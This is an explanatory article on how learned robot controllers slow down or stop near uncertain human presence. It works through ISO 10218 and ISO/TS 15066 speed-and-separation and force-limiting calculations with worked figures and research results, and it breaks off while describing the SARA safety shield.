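# How a learned robot controller should yield when it is uncertain about nearby people

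## The robot, the person and what it means to yield

In robotics, yielding means giving up speed, position or progress on a task because a person is near the robot or may be. Factory robots long had little need to yield because installations traditionally kept people out of the working area while the robot was active (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2016, technical specification ISO/TS 15066). Many robots now share a workspace with people, with no fence between them. A growing number are also controlled by a learned policy, a trained neural network that turns sensor readings, and sometimes an instruction, into motion commands. Such a robot often has to move or stop when its sensor data don't make clear whether anyone is near, where that person is or what they will do next.

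A robot arm at a workbench picks parts out of a tray and sets them in a fixture. A learned policy produces its motions. A worker stands about 1 m away, but a loaded pallet blocks most of the camera's view of her, so the image shows her head and one shoulder but not her hands. She may be reading a label, or she may be about to reach for a part.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) provide realistic numbers from a similar laboratory set-up in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. They used a ceiling-mounted UR10e, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots. A stereo camera tracked 18 points on the operator's body, and a combined radar and camera unit gave a second reading of the operator's position. For their standard speed-limiting controller, they assumed a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a 0.15 s delay before the arm starts to brake, a braking deceleration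 of 2.5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 0.25 m.

### From sensor to motor

The control loop has four components. Sensors measure the scene and the arm's posture. The policy takes those readings and outputs commands, such as target positions for the gripper. A low-level controller converts the commands into motor currents and corrects small errors as the arm moves. The motors then change the scene, and the sensors measure it again.

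These components run at different rates. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys the safety of vision-language-action (VLA) models, learned policies that turn images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. It describes two loops of safety checks around such a model: a slow one, at about 1 Hz, that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one, at about 100 Hz, that corrects individual movements. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre per cycle of the slow loop and a centimetre per cycle of the fast one. Many VLA models also output several future waypoints at once. If the worker steps forward while the robot is partway through them, the first useful response will probably have to come from something close to the motors. Parma and colleagues ran their controller at 500 Hz.

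*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), another survey, describes a similar division of labour. A planner that handles language and images selects a skill with adjustable safety parameters, and low-level components such as rate limiters enforce constraints while the arm moves.

### Motions nobody wrote down

An engineer who programs a path writes down or teaches a list of waypoints and speeds, and the arm repeats it every cycle. Training a policy adjusts the network's weights until its outputs resemble good demonstrations or earn a high reward. The network then computes each motion from the current sensor readings instead of following a list, so moving the tray by 5 cm changes the path, and a change in the lighting might too.

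This undermines the usual way of assessing risk. With a programmed path, an assessor can follow the arm through its cycle and mark where it could strike or trap someone, such as where the gripper comes down on the fixture or the elbow passes a post. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. They point out that physical contact tests rely on the experience of the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation, to choose the critical measurement points. A learned policy may have no stable set of such points. At the bench, the arm might approach the fixture from the left for a month, then from the right once someone has moved the tray, passing over a spot where the assessor had assumed a hand could safely rest.

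ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) defines the "robot application" under assessment as the robot system together with its workpieces, its task program and the supporting machinery. In a learned system, the nearest thing to a task program is the trained network, so retraining it arguably changes the application. Hartmann and colleagues report that the list of tasks an integrator must consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes application changes and software integration.

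Some of the old method carries over. An assessor cannot list every path the policy might produce, but can ask what the worst possible path would do inside a fixed volume, below a fixed speed and below a fixed force. The answer is useful only if something other than the policy enforces those limits. The limits also have to be tighter, because the worst of all possible motions is worse than the worst point on one known path. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, mentions STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which traces unsafe control actions back to causes such as delayed feedback or an incorrect model, but warns that STPA cannot guarantee that the analyst's model is complete. The survey also treats learned policies and filters as sources of evidence about components, whereas conformity with a standard is judged for the whole system in its operating conditions.

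### Five things the robot may not know

The simplest uncertainty is whether a person is there. If the worker crouches behind the pallet, the camera image looks the same as it would if she had left. Wherever something blocks the view, failing to detect a person does not establish that no one is there.

A robot can detect a person and still be uncertain of her position. The camera at the bench detects the worker's head, but the distance that matters is between the robot arm and the nearest part of her body, and an outstretched hand can be more than half a metre closer than her head. This is a good reason to track many points on the body, though a tracker can only estimate the positions of those hidden behind the pallet.

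The person's next movement is also uncertain. The conventional calculation assumes that a person approaches at constant speed. Parma and colleagues also used measured acceleration, which they assumed stays constant while the arm brakes. They acknowledge that real human motion is jerky and rely on the 0.25 m minimum gap to cover the resulting error.

The harm that contact would do is a separate unknown. It depends on which part of the body the arm hits, the shape of whatever the gripper is holding, and whether the body part can recoil. A hand caught between the gripper and the bench cannot recoil, a case engineers call clamping, or quasi-static contact. ISO 10218-2 gives separate limits for clamping and for contact where the body part can move away, across 29 regions of the body. A robot may locate the worker perfectly and still lack a good estimate of how sharp the part in its gripper is.

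Finally, the robot may not be able to stop in time, and may have a poor estimate of its own stopping distance. Suppose the arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s. By Parma and colleagues' figures, it travels 0.15 m before the brakes act and another 0.20 m while braking, taking 0.55 s in all. In that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.88 m. The arm and the person together cover 1.23 m, so if the worker is 1 m away, the arm is already going too fast, even if the camera sees her clearly. Stopping distance also depends on load and reach. Hartmann and colleagues report that, for robots without a built-in limit on stopping time or distance, ISO 10218-1 requires measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, payload and extension. A policy that picks up a heavier part than usual may therefore change the stopping distance without changing the commanded speed.

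A better camera reduces uncertainty about whether a person is there and where they are, but it doesn't improve the brakes. A padded gripper makes contact less harmful but doesn't make the worker's next step easier to predict. Slowing down is a common form of yielding partly because it helps with several of these problems at once. It shortens the stopping distance, softens most impacts and gives the sensors more time.

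### What counts as yielding

A robot arm is yielding when it slows beside a pallet because someone could be behind it, even if no one is there. Obstacle avoidance instead plans a path around a known shape and continues the task. This is enough for the pallet itself, which won't move into the arm's path as a person reaching for a part might.

The two overlap when a robot swerves away from a person. Parma and colleagues compared three controllers in simulated runs of 15,000 s, using the same pick-and-place task and the same recorded human movements. The first could only slow down along its path. It averaged 15% of the planned pace and completed 41 laps. The second could leave its path freely. It completed 994 laps but strayed a long way from the path. The third could slow down and also deviate within set bounds, which cut the mean path error by 63% compared with free swerving in simulation,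 and by about half on the real arm. The researchers object to free swerving because the arm may hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator. But the large gap between 41 and 994 laps suggests that a robot that can only slow down will get little done when someone works beside it all day.

Yielding has to work even when a worker has her back turned, so the robot must judge the danger itself. If she sees the danger and presses the emergency stop, she has already made that judgement, and the robot is obeying a command rather than yielding in this sense. The 2025 standard separates the emergency stop from a protective stop, which a device such as a scanner can trigger without anyone noticing the danger. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default performance level for each stop, using the ISO 13849 grades from a to e for how rarely a function may fail dangerously.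 The emergency stop has level c, and the protective stop has the stricter level d.

Switching the robot off is also different from yielding. A yielding robot normally keeps its power and sensors on, so it can resume work once the worker leaves or back away if she comes closer. Without power, an arm may sag under its own weight, and a gripper may drop its load. Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO 10218-1 now requires the arm to hold a safe position when power fails and treats gravity and stored energy as hazards.

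### Yielding by the policy and yielding by a safety function

An onlooker who sees the arm at the bench slow down could not tell which of two causes was responsible. The policy may have output slower motions, perhaps because the people who demonstrated the task slowed down near other people. Or a separate component may have measured the distance to the worker and reduced the speed regardless of the policy's output.

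The difference is in how reliable each has been shown to be. The failure of a safety function, such as a protective stop, would raise the risk of injury, so its maker must show how rarely it fails. For most industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 requires a reliability grade called performance level d. Hartmann and colleagues report a lower requirement, level b, for a new class of weak robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. A policy's tendency to slow down near people has no such grade. If a policy slowed down in 999 of 1,000 test encounters, and each shift had 50 encounters, it would fail about once every 20 shifts, assuming the tests resembled the factory floor.

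Research controllers often fall between the two. The one Parma and colleagues favour overrides the planned motion, and if it cannot compute a safe command, it brakes as hard as the motors allow. It acts as a safety function, but it ran on ROS 2, a general-purpose robotics framework, on an ordinary Ubuntu system. Good results in trials alone would not qualify it for a performance level.

A policy that yields is still useful because it can slow down early or wait at a convenient point in the task, whereas a safety function typically reacts only to distance and speed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* adds that repeated corrections from outside can push a robot into situations unlike its training data and make it less successful at the task. A policy that keeps its distance unprompted would trigger fewer of these corrections.

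### Four collaborative modes, then three

ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the robot and one for the application an integrator builds around it. The 2011 edition of Part 2 named four ways for people and robots to share a space but, according to Hartmann and colleagues, gave no details for implementing them. ISO/TS 15066 supplied them in 2016. The contents list of the 2025 edition has three collaborative methods, and the monitored stop has moved elsewhere.

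| Mode in ISO/TS 15066 (2016) | What the robot does | Place in ISO 10218-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | Stands still while a person is in the shared space | Clause 5.5.8, "monitored-standstill", among the safety functions |
| Hand guiding | Moves as a person leads it by hand | Clause 5.14.4, among the collaborative applications |
| Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) | Limits its speed by distance, so that it has stopped before contact is possible | Clause 5.14.5, among the collaborative applications |
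| Power and force limiting (PFL) | Allows contact but keeps force and pressure below limits for each body part | Clause 5.14.6, among the collaborative applications |

The reported count of three is therefore correct, although Hartmann and colleagues' comparison table still refers to four methods while citing these three clauses. A3 (2025), the US trade association that publishes the American version of the standard, confirms that "monitored standstill" replaces the older term. Monitored standstill is also now a function that any application can use, including an SSM application whose permitted speed has fallen to zero.

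ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. At the bench, for example, the same arm running the same policy may be safe to work beside when it handles foam blocks but not when it handles blades.

ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 as current, with a note that it is to be revised, although ISO says the new edition incorporates most of its requirements. Nelson Shea (2025), who led the committee that introduced the specification, wrote in *Warning! Explicit Content* that it will eventually become a standard of its own. Work on a first part, covering biomechanical thresholds, began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN.

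The bench is clearly within the scope of ISO 10218-2, which covers workplaces that keep the public out and admit working adults. The standard excludes hazards caused by the movement of a mobile platform, so it only partly covers a wheeled warehouse robot. It also excludes household use. Service robots come under a separate standard, ISO 13482, whose second edition ISO lists as a final draft awaiting approval.

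## Keeping enough distance to stop in time

A worker at the bench who is 1 m from a robot arm is too close if the arm approaches her at 1 m/s, but she may be far enough away if it moves more slowly. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) therefore sets a speed limit that falls as the person gets closer. The rule uses only a few measured quantities and school algebra, and it shows how much the robot must slow down to allow for most of what it does not know.

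### The six terms

The protective separation distance, S_p, is the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person can cover before the robot has stopped. At a constant walking speed, it equals that speed multiplied by the sum of the robot's reaction time and braking time.
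- S_r is the distance the robot covers during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a part of the body can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position.

When no sensor measures a person's speed, engineers assume a default. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives it as 1.6 m/s when the person is more than 0.5 m from the robot and 2.0 m/s when they are closer. The slower figure is a walking speed and the faster one is the speed of a reaching arm, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety-equipment maker Pilz.

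For the arm approaching the worker at 1 m/s, the first three terms add up to 1.23 m, the combined distance the arm and the worker travel before the arm stops. Parma and colleagues' minimum gap of 0.25 m replaces the other three terms, which brings the total to 1.48 m. Well over half of that is the worker's walking.

That share grows when the system reacts slowly. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) monitored a FANUC industrial arm with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the scene in three dimensions. They allowed 0.4 s for scanning and computing and 0.512 s for the arm to stop. With those values and their margins of about 0.2 m, an arm moving at 0.2 m/s needs a separation of 1.79 m from a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, who covers 1.46 m of that distance before the arm stops. A faster scanner would reduce the required separation,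 but slowing the arm further would hardly change it.

Podgorelec and colleagues put the error in the robot's position at about 0.1 mm, because sensors in its joints measure their angles. They allowed 0.1 m, a thousand times more, for the error in the person's position.

### From distance to permitted speed

A robot controller usually applies the formula in reverse, using a measured distance, d, to find the highest speed, v, at which the arm may approach.

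Suppose the arm brakes at a constant deceleration, a, after a reaction time, T. Braking from speed v takes v/a seconds and covers v²/(2a) metres. Let v_h be the person's speed, and let C now stand for all the fixed margins together. The arm is at its limit when the available distance exactly equals the distance needed:

d = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

This is a quadratic equation in v. Its positive solution is

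v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

For the bench, a is 2.5 m/s², T is 0.15 s, C is 0.25 m and v_h is 1.6 m/s. The robot arm may approach the worker at about 1.02 m/s when she is 1.5 m away and at about 0.56 m/s when she is 1.0 m away. The limit reaches zero at 0.49 m, which is the 0.25 m margin plus the 0.24 m she can walk during the reaction time. The faster default speed for a person's reaching arm hardly changes these limits, since it applies only below 0.5 m, where the robot has nearly stopped.

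If the arm could brake twice as hard, its speed limit at 1.0 m from the worker would rise from 0.56 to 0.91 m/s, but it would still have to be stationary at 0.49 m, because that distance doesn't depend on deceleration. Only a shorter reaction time or a smaller margin would let it keep moving closer to her. Stopping the arm does not rule out contact, since the worker can still walk into it.

### What ignorance costs

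Suppose the pallet hides the worker's hands, so the nearest part of her body could be 0.2 m closer than the tracker estimates. This adds 0.2 m to the margin. If the position is instead accurate but the detector takes 0.2 s longer to produce it, the reaction time increases by 0.2 s. The formula gives the speeds below.

| Condition at the bench | Limit at 1.5 m | Limit at 1.0 m | Arm stands still at |
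|---|---|---|---|
| Values as given | 1.02 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 0.49 m |
| 0.2 m more position error | 0.84 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 0.69 m |
| 0.2 s more delay | 0.62 m/s | 0.19 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Both | 0.45 m/s | 0 | 1.01 m |

At 1.0 m, the position error takes away about a third of the arm's speed and the delay takes away the other two thirds, so the arm stops even though the worker may only be reading a label. The delay has the larger effect because the worker may walk 0.32 m during the 0.2 s delay while the arm also keeps moving.

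Both accuracy and delay matter when choosing a perception system for a learned controller. A larger neural network may locate hands more accurately but take longer to run. At the bench, a network that removed 0.2 m of position error but added 0.2 s of delay would lower the robot's permitted speed.

The delay in the formula has to be the longest one, not the average. Bricher and Müller measured it for their camera system by having the robot controller flash a lamp and timing how long the robot took to slow to its permitted speed. The longest delays came when the lamp flashed just after the camera captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. Delays differed between detection methods, and each method was tested for 300 s, which gives only a rough idea of its worst case. Bricher and Müller note that a safety-rated system would also need allowances for communication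 delays and hardware faults. For conventional safeguards, Pilz describes a simpler practice in which engineers measure the response time ten times and use the highest value.

### Fixed zones and continuous calculation

Himmelsbach and colleagues explain that ISO/TS 15066 allows two ways of applying the formula. An integrator can calculate S_p once from worst-case values and draw a fixed zone around the robot, or the controller can recalculate S_p as the robot and the person move.

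A fixed zone must be large enough for the arm's top speed. At the bench, a top speed of 1 m/s requires a radius of 1.48 m, and 2 m/s requires 2.87 m. The arm runs at full speed until somebody crosses the boundary, then stops. The sensor only has to detect the crossing, and an assessor can check the boundary with a tape measure. But a worker who spends the shift 1.0 m from the arm would keep it stopped throughout, although the formula allows it to approach her at 0.56 m/s from that distance.

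To calculate the distance continuously, the controller needs a position for every part of the body that might come close. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* covers both the robot and the person with spheres centred on points such as an elbow or the middle of a robot link, and assumes a maximum human speed of 2 m/s throughout. At the bench, that more cautious assumption would reduce the speed limit at 1.0 m from 0.56 to 0.43 m/s.

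The tracker then becomes part of the safety function, and its errors can injure someone. Parma and colleagues report that, since a technical specification for vision-based protective devices was published in 2022, manufacturers have begun to offer certified systems that track people in real time. ISO's standard for positioning safeguards, ISO 13855 (*Safety of machinery*, 2024), covers stereo-vision devices. It also defines "speed and separation control", a safety function that maintains the separation distance by changing the machine's speed, its trajectory or both.

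Podgorelec and colleagues tested a continuous system on a real arm. For each LiDAR scan, their controller calculated S_p at four speed settings (0%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the programmed speed) and chose the fastest setting whose S_p did not exceed the measured distance. To pass the test, the arm had to stop farther from the person than the study's 0.2 m margin.

The arm moved at 0.2 m/s in 12 documented trials. It passed all five in which a person walked towards it at 0.4 m/s, stopping 21 to 32 cm from the person, but the closest stop cleared the margin by only about 1 cm. It failed one trial in which the person stood in its path and two in which the person reached towards it. In one of the reaching trials the scanner never detected the person's hands, and in the other it detected them too late. When a person approached at about 1.6 m/s, the arm passed only 6 of 10 runs.

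The arm stopped before contact in all four types of trial, but the system struggled when a person approached at 1.6 m/s, the formula's default walking speed. The scanner produced 4.8 frames per second, so a person walking at that speed moved 0.33 m between frames. The researchers had accounted for the scanning delay, which suggests that a correct calculation was not enough to make up for a slow, coarse sensor.

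### Sizing the zone from where people stand

Most working installations have fixed zones, and changing one means validating it again. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart tested a way to choose a better fixed zone from records of where people stand (*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, 2026). They worked in two production cells at two companies. In each cell, a laser scanner already stopped the robot when somebody entered an inner protective field and slowed it when somebody entered an outer warning field.

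The group added a depth camera that was not connected to the robot's controls. Over several shifts, software estimated each person's posture, projected their position onto the floor and built a heatmap of where people spent time. It also classified each person as working at the cell or passing by.

A large protective field allows a high speed but causes many stops, because people cross it on their way elsewhere. A small field causes fewer stops but requires a slower robot, since the stopping formula still applies. For each candidate field, the group calculated the permitted speed, v_j, then replayed the recorded movements to count how often the robot would have stopped, λ_j. They recommended the field with the lowest value of

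c_s λ_j + c_p(1 − v_j/v_nom)

where c_s is the cycle time lost per stop, c_p is the cost of running below normal speed and v_nom is the normal speed. An assumption of harder braking could rescue the speed in a small field, but the group warn that the drive train, the fixture and the workpiece limit how hard a heavy-duty robot can brake.

In both cells, people spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the rest of the zone. The group give dimensions for one cell, where the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, about 17%. With the bench arm's brakes and reaction time, the same change would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s, so fewer stops would have to save more time than the slower motion lost. The group report an average productivity gain of 9% across the two cells.

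The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The group call their figures indicative rather than statistically representative, and non-disclosure agreements prevented them from publishing the full data. They don't report the number of stops before and after the change or compare the cell with an unchanged one, so it is hard to tell how much of the 9% came from the new field. They also cite earlier work by Scalera and colleagues, whose controller resized its zones while the robot moved. That controller cut total task time by up to 26.5% against a comparable dynamic method and 60.8% against a static version of the ISO/TS 15066 rule, but under idealised perception.

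The safety argument is stronger than the productivity figure. The camera only produces a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviews and puts through the normal acceptance procedure. If the heatmap is wrong, the robot may stop too often or run too slowly, but the scanner will still stop it when somebody enters the field. The method also keeps the same stopping distance for people in rarely visited areas as for people in busy ones.

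The group could recruit only two companies, partly because firms did not want to reopen a safety concept that had already passed acceptance. They suggest using the method at the planning stage instead. That seems difficult, because records of where people stand exist only once a cell is running, and the group found that traffic differed noticeably between similar cells. A learned policy might add to the problem, because workers may begin to stand somewhere else if retraining changes where the arm sets down its parts.

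### Running, carrying and approaching unseen

The walking speed in the formula is a convention, and people can move faster. ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. If somebody 1.0 m away starts to run at 3 m/s towards an arm that is approaching them at its permitted 0.56 m/s, they reach the gripper in about 0.29 s, while the arm is still moving at 0.22 m/s. The 0.25 m margin would cover an approach of up to about 2.3 m/s, but only if position error had not already used it up.

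Assuming that everyone moves at 3 m/s would cover the runner, but it would cut the robot's permitted speed at 1.5 m from 1.02 to 0.55 m/s. Keeping walkways away from the arm or putting something solid in between is usually more sensible. In their early trials with a person, Podgorelec and colleagues placed a table between the person and the robot.

The calculation also leaves out objects in flight, since ISO 13855 does not apply to materials that a machine ejects or to parts that fall under gravity. This may not matter much at bench speeds, because a part that slips from the gripper at 1 m/s, 1 m above the floor, lands about 0.45 m further on, well inside the 1.48 m zone. A policy that has learned to toss parts into a bin is more worrying, because a thrown part can hit someone in the face even when the arm is standing still at a safe distance.

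Objects carried by the worker or the robot can shorten the gap between them. If the worker walks towards the arm with a metre-long pipe, a tracker that follows only points on her body overestimates the gap by up to a metre. The same error can occur on the robot's side if the model of the arm leaves out its load, as Podgorelec and colleagues' model did with a 20 cm wooden cube. A learned policy that picks up a different part every few seconds needs an up-to-date estimate of how far each one sticks out, and an error of 0.2 m in that estimate matters as much as the same error in the position of the worker's hands.

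A carried object can also hide the person. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed using thermal cameras to distinguish people from machines such as automated carts, so that the robot could keep a shorter distance from the machines. They could detect a person up to 4 m away, but found that clothing and protective equipment weaken the heat signal. The robot might therefore mistake a worker behind a tall trolley for a machine and keep the shorter distance, even though it had little information about her.

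A sensor cannot measure the distance to someone approaching from behind it until they enter its field of view. The LiDAR that Podgorelec and colleagues used covered only 40° in each direction, and obstacles created further gaps, which they call grey zones. They list two resulting failures, in which a person can suddenly emerge from a grey zone or can already be near the robot when monitoring starts. ISO also tells designers to consider undetected access and people already between the safeguard and the hazard.

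The cautious solution is to assume that a person is standing at the nearest point the sensor cannot see. If the edge of the pallet is 0.7 m from the gripper, the arm may then approach it at only 0.25 m/s, even when no one is behind the pallet. A second sensor on the far side would probably pay for itself quickly.

### When the robot changes course

All the speeds so far were calculated for an arm that keeps a constant speed during its reaction time and then brakes in a straight line. A programmed robot comes fairly close to this. Podgorelec and colleagues ran the robot's program in advance and recorded its joint positions every 8 ms, so their controller could look up where the arm would be instead of predicting it. A learned policy has no such recording. It may have a few waypoints ready, but it can replace them at the next update.

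Suppose the arm is approaching at 0.56 m/s with the worker 1.0 m away, and the policy accelerates it at 2.5 m/s² during the 0.15 s reaction time. The arm then starts to brake at 0.94 m/s rather than 0.56 m/s. The distance needed rises from 1.0 m to 1.38 m, so she could reach the arm before it had stopped. The formula Pilz gives for moving hazards under the 2024 standard includes a term for possible acceleration during the control system's response time. Alternatively, a speed cap between the policy and the motors prevents the arm from exceeding 0.56 m/s whatever the policy outputs.

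A cap on approach speed alone still lets the arm move fast near a worker, and a change of direction can then put it over the cap. Parma and colleagues count only the part of the arm's velocity that points along the line to the worker. An arm moving past her at 1.5 m/s, at right angles to that line, has an approach speed of zero. If the policy turns the arm 30° towards her, the approach speed becomes 0.75 m/s, which is over the limit for a distance of 1.0 m. Capping the total speed of every point on the arm would prevent this, but it would also slow down many harmless movements.

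Braking can also change the robot's path. The controller that Parma and colleagues favour lets the robot deviate further from its planned path during the hardest braking. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* accounts for the robot's motion by calculating a volume instead of a single distance. The volume contains all the space that the arm, the tool and the part could sweep through if a stop began at a given moment.

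They calculate this volume for each point on the trajectory being executed. With a learned policy, this works best if the controller ignores the policy once a stop begins and brakes in a predetermined way. The swept volume then depends on the arm's current joint positions and speeds, its load and its brakes, all of which the controller can measure or bound. If the policy can still steer during the stop, the volume has to include everywhere it might send the arm, so the worker has to stand further away.

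## How hard a robot may touch a person

Keeping a stopping distance doesn't work well when a worker and a robot arm need to reach into the same tray, because the arm at the bench has to stay still whenever she is within 0.49 m. Power and force limiting (PFL) lets the arm touch her, within limits set for each part of the body. PFL also helps when the robot is unsure where she is or what she will do next, because a gentle enough contact is harmless whenever it happens. How gentle the contact has to be depends on which part of her body is hit and what the arm hits it with.

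### What the limits measure

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based mainly on pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them to a study at the University of Mainz, which measured the force and pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain in 29 regions of the body. Pain usually starts before injury, so the limits leave some safety margin, at least for blunt objects.

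The Mainz researchers applied pressure slowly, whereas a collision begins with a short impact. The specification defines contact as transient if it lasts less than 0.5 s and quasi-static if it lasts longer. It allows twice as much force in transient contact, except on the skull, forehead and face. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 N for the first 0.5 s and 140 N after that.

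How long contact lasts is separate from whether the body part can recoil (free contact) or is clamped. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, showed that the specification does not separate the two, since it defines transient contact by both its short duration and the person's freedom to recoil. Contact in which an arm pins a hand to the bench and springs back after 0.2 s therefore fits no clear category. By their calculation, an assessor who treated the hand as free would let a UR10e strike it at 1.25 m/s, while one who treated it as immovable would allow 0.28 m/s. They didn't test the higher speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N their measuring device could take.

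### From a force limit to a speed limit

A controller can set the arm's speed before a collision but not the force of the impact, so it needs a way to convert between them. The specification models the collision as two masses joined by a spring of stiffness k, which represents soft tissue. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is the inertia a person would feel at the point of contact, and m_H is the effective mass of the body part.

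If the robot hits the body part at relative speed v, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. Conservation of momentum gives that common speed as m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The energy now stored in the tissue is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass. A spring under force F stores F²/(2k), so setting the two energies equal gives

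v = F/√(μk)

where F is the force limit and v is the highest permitted speed at impact.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that the specification's speed limit is too conservative because it assumes a fully inelastic collision, with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula for the limit doesn't need this assumption, because any rebound happens after the force has peaked.

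For the hand, Kirschner and colleagues list the standard's values as a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists 40 kg, 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for transient contact. The UR10e at the bench has an effective mass of 10.87 kg under the specification's rule. The reduced mass μ for a free hand is then 0.57 kg, and the formula gives a maximum speed of 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.36 m/s. A clamped body part behaves as though its mass were infinite, so μ becomes the robot's effective mass.

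| Body part | Free, 280 N | Clamped, 280 N | Clamped, 140 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.36 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Chest | 0.61 m/s | 0.54 m/s | 0.27 m/s |

A free hand can take a faster impact than the chest because it is light and the robot knocks it aside. If the hand is clamped, the chest can take the faster impact. Doubling the robot's effective mass would lower the speed limit by only about 1% for a free hand, but by 29% for a clamped one.

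Zanella and colleagues object that the standard's method uses the lower quasi-static force limit for clamping but leaves the mass of the body part unchanged. For the hand at the bench, that method would allow 0.68 m/s, more than four times the 0.16 m/s in the table.

### How well the formula predicts real impacts

Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into a device that imitates a clamped hand, at speeds that should have been safe according to the formula. Near the centre of the workspace, all four exceeded the 280 N limit, with peak forces of 289 N for a Franka Emika arm, 316 N for the UR10e, 368 N for a KUKA and 427 N for a Techman TM5. Further out, three of the four stayed below the limit. For a person's back, the formula usually overestimated the force. They concluded that engineers should not use the formula to estimate impact forces on the hand.

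One possible source of error is the specification's estimate of the robot's mass, which is half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the payload. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, call this rule incorrect and prefer the reflected mass, which depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues found that the rule usually overestimates the mass, which makes the speed limit too low, but that in some postures it can underestimate the mass and make the limit too high.

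A better estimate of mass doesn't necessarily make the robot safer. For the Franka arm, the simple rule gives 5.54 kg, while the reflected mass is 2.9 kg. When Kirschner and colleagues used the lower figure, the permitted speed rose from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s and the measured force rose from 289 to 413 N. The overestimate had apparently compensated for something the formula leaves out, such as how quickly the arm detects contact and brakes. They recommend measuring the forces instead, but estimate that this takes over five hours for three contact points and two body parts. A learned policy may also have no fixed points to measure.

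Thumm and colleagues also criticise a reduced-speed mode in the standard that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. By the formula, a clamped hand would feel more than 280 N at that speed only if the robot's effective mass were above about 17 kg. The Techman's effective mass was 11.35 kg under the simple rule, yet it produced 427 N at 0.28 m/s, which scales to about 380 N at 0.25 m/s. The criticism seems to hold even for an ordinary collaborative arm, at least where a hand can be clamped. A free hand would feel no more than about 53 N.

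According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes the existing PFL limits and calculations unchanged in an annex. ISO said in 2016 that it expected the limits to evolve, and the work on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025 may lead to revisions.

### What the robot loses by not knowing

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much a robot must slow down when it lacks information about a possible contact. They used a Franka Emika Panda, a light arm, without a tool. If the robot could hit only a free hand and its reflected mass is known, it may move at 2.21 m/s on average. If clamping cannot be ruled out, the limit falls to 26% of that speed, and also using the simple mass rule reduces it to 14%. If the body part is unknown, the robot has to assume the face, and the limit is then 0.10 m/s, about 5% of the original speed. The starting speed is higher than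 the 280 N limit would allow, so the percentages are probably more useful than the speeds.

The pallet at the bench increases the risk because it hides the worker's hands and could also trap them. At 0.10 m/s, the arm would take 10 s to move 1 m.

### The SARA shield

Thumm and colleagues designed the SARA shield to recover some of this speed for robots whose paths are not known in advance. A shield is a component between the policy and the motors that lets a command through only if the robot will still have a verified way to stop afterwards. In each control cycle, SARA adds a complete braking manoeuvre to the next small step of the intended motion and checks the whole sequence. If the check fails, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

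SARA first checks whether contact is possible. For each body part and each link of the arm, it calculates a reachable set, which contains every position that part or link could occupy during the sequence. It assumes that the person may move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction and allows for sensor error and delay. If the person's sets don't overlap the arm's, no contact is possible and the motion can go ahead.

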